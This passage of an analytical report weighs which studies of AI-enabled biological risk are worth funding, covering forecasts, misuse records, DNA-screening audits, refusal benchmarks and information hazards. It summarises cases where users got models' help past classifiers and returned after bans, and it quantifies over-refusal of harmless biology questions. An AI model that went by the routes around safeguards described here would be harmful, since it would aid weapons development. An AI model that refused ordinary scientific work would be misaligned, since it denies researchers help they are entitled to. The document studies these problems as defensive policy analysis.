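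Forecasters have a poor record of anticipating improvements in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance.

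Experts have also underestimated AI progress more recently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Forecasters have underestimated how fast models improve on tests, but those who forecast the Active Site trial overestimated how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory. Raising every forecast about AI would therefore make the second error worse. The result of repeating the trial would depend on both factors.

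Choosing the right people to ask is not a reliable solution either. On questions about AI benchmarks, the Active Site trial and the cost of green hydrogen, superforecasters expected less change than experts did. They were less accurate than experts on the benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. This looks more like a general expectation of slow change than insight into any of these subjects. In the tournament, people who were more accurate on short-run questions did not hold noticeably different views on long-run risks, so a good record is little help in deciding whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust.

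The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But the median did not beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. Nobody can apply that algorithm to wet-lab uplift yet, because there has been only one large trial. A second trial with the same tasks would establish a trend to continue, even if its result were unsurprising.

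For the $2.5 billion safeguard, a funder may not need to settle how likely a surprise is. The possibility of a 25% result makes repeating the trial worth $10 million a year if the chance of that result is 1%, and $200 million if it is 20%, both well above the trial's cost. Finding a government that is seriously considering such a safeguard and would act on the trial's result would be more useful than a better forecast of that result.

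### Measuring how far a finding would change beliefs

Forecasting researchers have their own way of scoring questions by how informative they are. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk. The researchers linked these events in a diagram called a conditional tree, which shows how the probability of extinction changes as each event happens.

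The team turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Thirteen of the questions went on to a longer survey, in which the superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. For every question, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the risk of extinction if it did.

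McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures an expected change in belief, not an improvement in a decision. With A for the final outcome and c for the event in the question, the formula is:

Score = P(c) × KL(P(A | c), P(A)) + P(not c) × KL(P(A | not c), P(A))

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a new probability p and an old one q, it is:

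KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is high only if the event would change the estimate a lot and has a fair chance of happening. People who start out nearly certain can only have low scores, so McCaslin and colleagues divide each score by the person's highest possible score, which is the score for finding out whether A itself will happen.

Suppose someone puts the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.3%, thinks a repeat of the Active Site trial has a 5% chance of a 25% result, and would raise the risk estimate to 0.7% if that happened. Any other result would then lower the estimate to about 0.28%. The trial would score about 0.5% of the maximum. The best question in *Conditional Trees* scored 6.3%, and the best of the ten popular questions it took from forecasting websites for comparison scored 0.28%.

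Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The interviews therefore seem to be a good way to find useful questions, although only eight people rated the questions and their ratings varied widely. Quick ratings were less reliable. The researchers randomly chose two questions that had done badly in the quick round and included them in the longer survey, where experts' ratings placed one of them second among the questions due by 2030.

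#### Why a change of belief is not enough

The score doesn't account for the cost of a safeguard or the size of the loss. In the example, the trial scores 0.5% whatever decision the government faces. But the possible 25% result is worth $50 million a year if the safeguard costs $2.5 billion, and nothing if it costs $1 billion or $5 billion. At $1 billion, the government would adopt the safeguard after any result, and at $5 billion it would reject it even after the alarming one.

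Dividing by the maximum can also hide large differences in expected losses. Suppose two people would both raise their estimates by the same proportion after a 25% result, but one starts at a risk of 0.005% and the other at 1%. The trial would score about 0.3% for the first person and 0.6% for the second. The second person expects losses 200 times as large, so such similar scores are of little use for deciding how much to spend.

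The same event can change people's estimates in opposite directions. One of the 13 questions was whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would become feasible by 2030. Superforecasters said that such pathogens becoming feasible by then would almost double their estimate of extinction from AI, while experts said on average that it would lower theirs by about a fifth. Only four to six experts answered each question, so this difference may be noise, but a single average score would not show it. McCaslin and colleagues have a separate measure, the value of discrimination, for how much they expect the answer to a question to reduce the disagreement between two people. It could be useful when disagreement prevents a decision.

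A harder problem is that people may respond to a warning. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why the experts thought a serious AI incident would make extinction more likely, since it might also frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that few experts had answered and that those who did might not expect such an incident to prompt much response. In a related project, worried participants said that a series of deadlier incidents would lower their estimate of the risk.

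An alarming trial result would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also persuade developers to strengthen their safeguards. A forecaster who expects them to do so will raise their risk estimate less, so the trial will get a lower score because people are likely to act on it. To avoid this, a survey should ask forecasters to estimate the risk after each result twice, once assuming the proposed safeguard is in place and once assuming it is not.

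The belief-based score is still useful for ruling studies out. If no possible result would change anyone's estimate of the risk or of how well a safeguard works, the study cannot improve a decision that depends on those estimates. McCaslin and colleagues also see choosing questions as one stage of a larger process, in which forecasters estimate the effects and costs of different policies and researchers then ask policymakers whether the answers are useful.

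For biological risk, a funder could do much of this with less work. The interviews were the most laborious part of *Conditional Trees*, and a funder that already has a list of proposed studies can skip them. Forecasters can estimate the chance of each result and how high the risk would be given that result, and the officials or developers who will make the decision can say what they would do in each case.

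## Records of real use and tests of safeguards

Forecasters have to guess how many people would try to use AI for an attack and how well a safeguard would stop them. Records of real use show what people have asked AI systems to do, which provides some evidence of how many would try. Tests of safeguards provide evidence of how well a safeguard would work. Neither measures uplift, but both usually cost less than a wet-lab trial.

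### What developers publish about misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the most detailed public record of biological misuse. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists and most involving state-supported research. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no private company had published such evidence before.

In one case, a researcher asked for help with a grant application to make a virus more transmissible at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier, a program that checks requests for dangerous content, blocked the request. In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how a virus adapts to new hosts. The classifiers kept this work off the company's stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. In a third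 case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned toxins that also have medical uses. The classifier let most of that work through by design, since its purpose is to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It chose the cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to who usually misuses Claude. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic does not say how many of the rest it found worrying. Such a search would not find a lone attacker, so novices' absence from the published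 cases is not evidence that they aren't trying.

It is hard to judge a user's intent from a conversation. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Had they used a chatbot, even a perfect record of their questions would have looked innocent. People who state a violent aim are easier to catch, but they are probably less likely to succeed.

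OpenAI's published figures contain less about biology. Pearl (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. According to the article, OpenAI found hundreds of users asking about these subjects in the summer of 2025. The company said most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It says it notifies them when a threat is credible and real.

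A year later, OpenAI was reporting more people, with over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. But the referrals cover all kinds of violence. A separate figure for biology, with the number of conversations staff reviewed to find those cases, would take OpenAI little effort to provide and would be much more useful to a risk modeller.

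### Violent groups and past attacks

Research on violent groups starts with people whose intent is clear. According to The Irish Times, University of Cambridge researchers reported in July 2026 that militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had used AI tools from at least five companies for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. Anthropic also found a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all of them. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed.

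These cases show that people with violent aims will use commercial chatbots to develop weapons, but not that the chatbots made much difference. Boko Haram members reportedly asked one how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and Pearl points out that a good book on the subject would probably have helped them as much. The cases also don't show any interest in biology. They suggest that one company's records are incomplete, because a group that uses five companies' tools leaves only part of its activity with each.

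The record of historical attacks is longer but contains very few cases. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult deliberately contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo carried out a chemical attack with nerve gas on Tokyo commuter trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Neither group used anything that could have started a pandemic.

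There are too few cases to estimate how often attacks will happen, but the cases could still help with other parts of a risk model. For every known attempt, a historian could record what training the attackers had, which barrier stopped them and whether better advice would have got them past it. Righetti estimates that about a quarter of capable science graduates would manage the practical side of an attack. That estimate rests largely on judgement, and even 30 well-documented attempts would be a useful check on it. This research needs archives and interviews, so it should cost far less than a trial.

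### What a low count means

Suppose a developer detects only five serious attempts in a year to get help with a biological weapon. The count could be low because few people are interested, because the developer misses most attempts, or because its safeguards discourage people from trying. Modest safeguards may be enough if interest is low, while poor detection would justify spending more on monitoring. If safeguards are deterring people, relaxing them because of the low count would be a mistake.

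Detection is the easiest of these to measure. Outside testers could hold realistic conversations with the model, without telling the reviewers, and count how many the reviewers flag. If the reviewers flag 40 out of 50, the five attempts they found imply a total of about six. If they flag only three, the total is about 83. Repeating the test each year would also make trends easier to interpret, because a better classifier raises the number of attempts found even when nobody's behaviour has changed.

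Another method is to have two teams search the same records independently. If one finds 20 attempts, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because a user who hides well from one team is likely to hide well from the other.

Deterrence is harder to measure because people who give up on one model may go to another. After Anthropic banned the accounts in its first biological case, the operator was back within days, and some of the work moved to another company's model. A developer that saw only its own records might have mistaken this for deterrence. Researchers would need records from several companies, ideally from before and after a safeguard came in:

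| Reason for a low count | Result of hidden tests | Records at other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest | Reviewers find most of them | Few attempts, before and after the safeguard |
| Poor detection | Reviewers miss most of them | Possibly many more attempts, if detection is better there |
| Deterrence | Reviewers find most of them | Fewer attempts after the safeguard than before |
| Attempts moving elsewhere | Reviewers find most of them | More attempts after the safeguard than before |

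The evidence will never be complete, because people who run a model on their own machines leave no records with any company. Still, a funder could learn a lot by paying for hidden tests and for a trusted body to compare companies' records. Developers would have to agree to both, so a funder should get their agreement before spending much on design.

### Audits of DNA screening

Researchers can test DNA screening at several points, with very different results. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, NIST sent sequences to the developers of screening software without saying which ones were dangerous. Every tool flagged more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. In most disagreements, a single tool differed from the rest, often because its developers defined a dangerous sequence differently.

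A 2024 audit by Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested suppliers instead of software. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed a dangerous virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. The consortium replied that its members had screened correctly, because they knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

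That objection limits what the audit shows. The audit counts a supplier that noticed the sequence but trusted the customer the same as one that noticed nothing, so we can't tell from it how suppliers would have treated an unknown customer. It does suggest that good software is not enough, because a supplier also has to check the customer and decide what to do about a warning.

A better design would vary the customer and the sequence separately. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a similar project, planned for 2024 and 2025 with support from Sentinel Bio. The project uses customers with different attributes and sequences with different levels of risk, and examines how suppliers follow up. If suppliers accept a risky order from a well-known university but refuse the same order from an unknown company, better software will not fix the problem.

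An audit of 38 suppliers could not confirm that the industry had reached Sentinel Bio's 90% target for recognising dangerous sequences. If 34 of them passed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 75% to 97%. Monrad and colleagues also want public information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would fill a dangerous order, so an audit should publish totals rather than names. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* similarly argues that less than full coverage can work as long as nobody knows which suppliers don't screen, and estimates that about 80% of suppliers need to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully.

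The cost of screening also needs study, because it is one reason suppliers don't screen. Gammack says screening delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer has a legitimate purpose. A trial that found a cheaper check equally reliable could persuade more suppliers to adopt it, even if the trial revealed nothing new about attackers.

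### Refusal benchmarks and false refusals

A refusal benchmark measures whether a model declines to answer dangerous questions, whereas a capability benchmark such as the Virology Capabilities Test measures what it knows. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models with 542 questions written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them for general users, but could answer 149 of those for verified scientists. It should answer the remaining 144 questions, which are harmless, though many are close to a dangerous subject.

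The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the risky questions. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones, but the more cautious models tended to answer fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of risky questions, also refused about 24% of the harmless ones, mainly those near the boundary between harmless and risky.

Greater caution does not always reduce a model's usefulness this much. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its handling of harmless ones had barely changed. The scores are also unstable, since two of the other three models had become noticeably less cautious within weeks.

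BioTIER records whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct or useful. A weak model that answers everything badly may be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses 90% of the time. The benchmark also asks each question without follow-up, so it does not measure how well a safeguard works against a persistent user. A high refusal score for one model may do little to lower the overall risk, because the most permissive model tested answered 95% of the risky questions. A funder would learn more by combining refusal scores with a check on the quality of the answers.

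False refusals matter because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. If one biology request in 100,000 were dangerous, a filter that blocked 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

BioTIER's figures don't measure this burden, because its questions deliberately include many borderline ones that scientists may seldom ask. A better study would sample real requests from verified scientists and record how often the model refused, how much time the scientists lost and whether they gave up on the work. Suppose 100,000 scientists each make ten requests a week for 50 weeks, a false refusal wastes ten minutes, and their time is worth $60 an hour. A filter that wrongly refuses 4% of requests costs them $20 million a year, and one that refuses 16% costs $80 million. These figures exclude any research that scientists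 abandon, which could be the larger loss.

### Studying the threat or the safeguard

Decision-makers often choose safeguards with little evidence about how well they work. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) recommends developing seven groups of measures, chosen for their projected feasibility and impact. Projections are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but a test could show that a favoured measure does not work.

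A study of the safeguard can be worth more than a study of the threat, because it bears directly on the choice and because safeguards are easier to measure. Suppose a developer that counts the public's losses as its own is considering the filter above. Each of three quantities is equally likely to have its low or its high value:

| Unknown | Possible values | Value of learning it exactly | Accuracy of a realistic study | Value of that study |
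|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual loss without the filter | $100 million or $300 million | $10 million | 60% | 0 |
| Share of the loss that the filter averts | 10% or 50% | $15 million | 90% | $11 million |
| Annual cost to scientists | $20 million or $80 million | $10 million | 90% | $7 million |

Without a study, the filter averts an average of $60 million a year in losses and costs $50 million, so the developer adopts it. A reassuring study of the threat would lower the expected loss from $200 million to $180 million. The filter would still avert $54 million, so the developer would adopt it anyway and the study would be worth nothing. A disappointing test of the filter would lower the expected amount averted to $28 million, and the developer would drop it. Even a perfect study of the threat would be worth slightly less than this imperfect test.

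The accuracy figures are assumptions, and 90% may be too high for the filter. Researchers can measure what a filter refuses, but the share of the loss it averts also depends on the other safeguards and on whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere. RAND (2026) proposes nine layers of protection, because attackers might get past any one of them. If a filter stops 80% of attackers and DNA screening stops 80% of the rest, together they stop 96%. But if attackers skilled enough to get past the filter can usually get past screening too, screening adds much less. Testing both layers with the same simulated attackers would show how often those who get past the filter also get past screening.

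Sometimes it is better to study the threat than the safeguard. If earlier tests have established what a filter does and what it costs, only the size of the threat is still unknown.

Neither study has any value if the developer would adopt the filter whatever the result. The developer would do so if the losses in the example were ten times as large, because the filter would then avert at least $100 million in losses a year, more than the $80 million it could cost.

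The new US policy already requires DNA screening for federally funded buyers. Another audit showing that some suppliers fail would not change that requirement, although it might help persuade Congress to cover everyone else, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants. NIST still has to decide how strict its screening standards should be. An audit that compared two possible standards, including how many legitimate orders each would delay, could change that decision.

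## Dangerous findings as a cost of research

An audit of DNA suppliers can help regulators write better standards. If it names the suppliers that missed a dangerous order, it also helps anyone who wants to place such an order. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) calls this an information hazard, a risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The expected harm from a study's findings reduces its net value, and for a few studies it could outweigh the benefits.

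### How a finding can help an attacker

Bostrom describes many kinds of information hazard, and three of them matter most for studies of AI and biology.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as those in a blueprint for a weapon. Transcripts of a wet-lab trial could create one if they contained a model's correct advice about a difficult step.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Just learning that something is possible can show people that it is worth trying. One of the specialists in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, which collects 11 views on managing information hazards, points out that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. If a trial showed that AI helped experts do something new and dangerous, publishing the success rate alone could create an idea hazard.

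An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards information that is already public, which can help an attacker work out which of the many ways to do harm are promising. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) quotes a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce. A value-of-information analysis can create the same problem, because a published ranking of the barriers that matter most shows an attacker which ones to work on.

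The size of the hazard depends on what attackers already know. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that a finding is more dangerous if it adds a lot to what is publicly available, solves the hardest part of a problem, or makes up for something else attackers lack, such as money or equipment. They add that if the attackers are few and sophisticated, they would probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. Unskilled attackers might never make it on their own. An expert reviewer could therefore dismiss a finding as obvious when it would be useful to a novice.

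### Why an adversary changes the value of information

Free information cannot make a lone decision-maker worse off on average if they know how reliable it is, because they can ignore it. This may not hold when an adversary learns the same thing, because the adversary can act on it even if the defender ignores it.

Suppose one of ten DNA suppliers does not screen its orders, and an attacker has one attempt and a 10% chance of picking that supplier by guessing. If an auditor publishes the supplier's name, the attacker will go straight there and succeed unless the supplier has fixed the problem first. Publication therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success only if the chance of a fix in time is above 90%. If the chance of a fix in time is 50%, publication raises the attacker's chance of success to 50%, while telling only the supplier and the regulator lowers it to 5%.

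Information can hurt a defender even if the adversary never learns what it is. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can win, because the other driver knows that the blindfolded driver will not see when to swerve. Bostrom uses the term "commitment hazard" for the risk that knowing more will make a threat or promise less believable. This risk probably matters more to governments that make threats than to a funder choosing between trials.

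### How much added risk would cancel a study's value

In the invented safeguard example, the study has a net value of $10.9 million before any allowance for dangerous findings. Suppose its findings could help someone cause an event that would do $1 trillion of damage. The study would then do more harm than good if its findings raised the probability of that event by more than $10.9 million ÷ $1 trillion, or about 1 in 90,000.

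This increase is less than 1% of the 0.15% annual risk that Righetti estimates for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker without AI. His 90% range for that estimate is more than 1,000 times as wide as the increase.

The break-even increase in risk depends on the size of the event and the value of the study. It is about 1 in 14,000 for a $150 billion catastrophe, which the example's figures could be based on. A study that informs a more expensive decision can justify more risk. If repeating the Active Site trial were worth $50 million, as it was under one set of assumptions about a $2.5 billion safeguard, the break-even increase for a $1 trillion event would be about 1 in 20,000.

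A funder can also compare probabilities directly, without estimating the damage. In the $150 billion version of the example, the study has a 16% chance of leading the government to adopt a safeguard that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. It also has an 8% chance of raising a false alarm that leads the government to adopt one that lowers the probability by only 1 in 15,000. On average, the study therefore lowers the probability by about 1 in 6,000. If its findings raise the probability by more than that, the study makes a catastrophe more likely overall.

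The harm can also last much longer than the benefit, because nobody can withdraw a published finding. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. Other people would discover it in ten years anyway, so publishing it now would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but on their assumptions it adds 2.5% of the original total. At 0.15% a year, the total risk over 30 years is about 4.4%, so publication would add about 0.11 percentage points, or 1 in 900. That is still about 100 times the break-even increase for the study in the safeguard example.

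Most studies of AI and biology would reveal nothing as dangerous as a new weapon design. A trial that counts how many novices can grow harmless cells should be far less dangerous, but nobody can say with confidence whether it raises the risk by 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

### What to do without a reliable estimate

Asking experts for the probability does not solve the problem, because they may be wrong. Suppose reviewers conclude that a study would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. If there is a 1% chance that they have missed something, and the true increase would then be 1 in 1,000, the average increase is about 1 in 100,000. An increase that large would cancel nearly all of the study's value in the safeguard example. The result depends almost entirely on how often reviewers miss something, which is also unknown.

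Lewis and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. But a funder that rejected every study that could conceivably carry a 1 in 90,000 risk would fund almost nothing and would turn down even research that makes catastrophes less likely. The funder needs rules it can apply without knowing the probability.

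#### Exclusion rules

A funder can refuse certain kinds of study no matter how useful they look, most clearly those that ask people or AI models to devise new ways of causing harm. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise discussion groups against such brainstorming. They consider it generally safe to discuss how well language models can explain long-known weapons, including published ways of measuring this, but warn that information about models' ability to suggest novel weapons could be hazardous.

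This distinction is close to the one between Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. That creates a problem for a funder, because evidence about CB-2 is more likely to change the company's decisions. Refusing to fund any such studies would mostly leave developers to test their own models. A funder could instead rule out open-ended searches for new threats and allow expert trials that use harmless tasks.

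Funders often lose little by excluding searches for new threats, because the findings would not change what anyone does. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that the best response to many specific threats may be the measures people already plan to take against all of them, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly. If so, learning about one more threat has an EVSI close to zero.

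There are exceptions. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice. Critics said the paper could help someone make a human disease resistant to vaccines. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. A funder could allow for such cases by letting a small group study a specific threat if the group could develop a countermeasure.

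#### Staged review

A funder can also approve a study in stages and stop it if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. RAND's Meselson Center has developed a process of this kind for its own biosecurity research, which Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, describe:

1. Researchers submit a short form with their proposal. They state whether the project is likely to reveal a new hazard, create another instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. If the answer is yes or maybe, they describe the information, who might misuse it, how bad the harm could be and how they would limit it. They also describe the benefits.
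2. The organisation's leaders decide whether the project can go ahead and with what precautions. For difficult cases they can convene a review panel that includes outside specialists.
3. Researchers complete a second form of 16 questions within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. By then they should know more about what the project will produce.
4. They score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. They average the scores of each kind, convert the two averages into "anchored" scores and find the matching cell in a five-by-five grid. The cell gives a risk group, and each group has a recommendation.
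5. Researchers complete both forms again at the end of the project, before publication. Leaders compare the answers with the earlier ones and look for hazards that nobody expected.

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead, with no special action |
| Intermediate | Go ahead, but leave hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data out of the publication |
| High | Go ahead, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
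| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls into the intermediate group.

The first form usually takes less than half an hour and the second about an hour, so the process adds little work to a trial. The scores are the weakest part. The lowest likelihood score combines two categories from a US intelligence standard, together covering probabilities up to 20%, so 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 10 get the same score. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that such grids work worst for small probabilities. For an event that would cost $1 trillion, for instance, treating probabilities of 0.01% and 1% as the same would equate an expected loss of $100 million with one of $10 billion. They suggest calculating expected values directly for unlikely but very severe events, but nobody can estimate the probability this requires. The framework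 is more useful for making researchers think about the hazard at three points when they can still act on it.

The review panel only advises, and the centre makes the final decision. A funder that wants a more independent check could pay in instalments, each conditional on an outside panel's approval.

#### Stopping points

It is best to set the conditions for stopping before the study begins. The researchers might agree to pause if a model produces advice that the reviewers consider both new and dangerous, or if far more participants succeed than anyone predicted.

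Waiting until publication to restrict a dangerous finding can increase the risk. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended against publishing two influenza papers after a researcher had already presented some of the work at a conference. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute this late draws attention to the finding and shows attackers which methods experts fear most. Bostrom similarly argues that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

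### Ways to make a study less dangerous

Researchers can often replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. The Active Site trial did this by using a harmless virus and keeping the stages separate. Hong and colleagues report that an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing before authorising publication. These precautions leave some doubt about how well the results apply to a real attack.

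Publishing only summary results withholds many of the details that an attacker could use. This does not necessarily make the study less useful, because a government deciding on a safeguard may need only the success rates with and without AI. But summaries do not remove an idea hazard, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details, and they make it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes.

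Restricted access is a compromise that lets approved researchers, but not the public, see the transcripts or data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of protecting data about pathogens. Reviewers often disagree about what to restrict. The National Academies describe the long review that took place before Microsoft and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience published a report. James Diggans of Twist said that the reviewers' opinions varied widely and that the most cautious tended to have too much influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. If ten reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless passage, and one objection is enough to remove it, the passage has about a 65% chance of being removed.

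The opposite problem arises when many people can publish independently. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that if 24 people discover a hazard and keep quiet, the 25th can still release it. If each of the 25 has a 5% chance of publishing, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. A funder should therefore not let a single reviewer block publication or a single research team decide alone whether to publish.

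Researchers can also take a dangerous finding to a government, which may be able to fix the weakness. One specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours says that people outside government lack clear guidance on how to do this. A funder could arrange a government contact before the study starts. But a member of RAND's expert panel says it is very hard to control where information goes once a government has it. Governments may also keep it from people who need it. Another specialist complains that officials do not share every sequence they consider dangerous with the people who check DNA orders.

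### The cost of secrecy

Secret findings are harder to check. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. This made it harder for others to work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. A specialist who spoke to 80,000 Hours suspects that biosecurity researchers' accounts of the main threats contain serious mistakes that nobody can correct, because too few people have seen the details.

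Secrecy also makes findings less persuasive, because outsiders cannot check them. The essay *Propaganda or Science* checked every source on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models, and concluded that none provided good evidence. The best were statements by Anthropic, but they relied on data that nobody outside the company could see. Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI developers and found that the most common ones used public benchmarks, which outsiders can check but whose implications for the actual risk were uncertain.

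This loss can go into the same calculation as the hazard. Suppose the government in the safeguard example would certainly act on an alarm from a published study, but would have only a 60% chance of acting if the data were secret. Secrecy would lower the study's EVSI from $12.8 million to $7.7 million. It would be worth the $5.1 million loss only if it prevented an increase of at least 1 in 200,000 in the chance of a $1 trillion event. It seems plausible that publishing a detailed account of how experts overcame a dangerous obstacle would increase the risk that much, but much less plausible that publishing the number of novices who managed to grow cells would.

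Specialists disagree about how often the benefits of secrecy outweigh its harms. An older National Research Council report concluded that restricting information was unlikely to reduce misuse and would probably weaken security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information*. One specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours thinks the case for openness has weakened as synthetic DNA has become easier to get, at least for the genetic sequences of newly discovered pathogens. Another worries more about exciting stories than accurate ones, because a realistic account of the expense, delays and chance of getting caught would deter most attackers.

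If that is right, publishing a trial in which most novices fail could slightly reduce the number of people who try. But if a funder published only reassuring results, readers and attackers would soon learn to treat silence as bad news. It would be better to promise before the trial starts to publish the main success rates whatever they are, unless an agreed stopping rule applies. The transcripts can stay restricted, as long as independent reviewers, including at least one known sceptic, can read them and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

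## How quickly findings go out of date

A trial tests only the AI models that its participants use. Active Site's wet-lab trial with novices ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and four frontier models launched during those eight weeks, according to Righetti's article for METR. Hong and colleagues gave participants two new models, but GPT-5 arrived with less than a third of the sessions left and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Their paper appeared on 18 February 2026, about eight months after the trial began.

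New AI models still come out much faster than trials. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic alone assessed at least four models for biological risk: Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5. Yet specialists continue to rely on the 2025 trial. Chan and colleagues cited it in September 2026 as evidence about laboratory uplift, and nobody seems to have published a repeat. A funder therefore needs to estimate a study's shelf life, or how long its findings stay relevant to decisions as AI models improve.

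### A formula for shelf life

The simplest assumption is that a finding loses half its relevance at regular intervals. Suppose a study would be worth v a year if it were fully relevant, its relevance halves every h years, and its results arrive d years after the researchers choose which models to test. Its total value is then:

Total value = v × (h / ln 2) × 2^(−d/h)

If a study's findings are worth v per year when fresh, and that yearly value halves every h years, results that arrived at once would be worth v × (h / ln 2) in total, where ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2) is about 0.69. That equals about 1.44 × h years at full value. If the results take d years to arrive, the total falls to v × (h / ln 2) × 2^(−d/h), where the last term is the share of the value that remains after the delay.

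In the invented safeguard example, the government's study was worth $12.8 million a year. If the government can change its decision at any time, the total values are:

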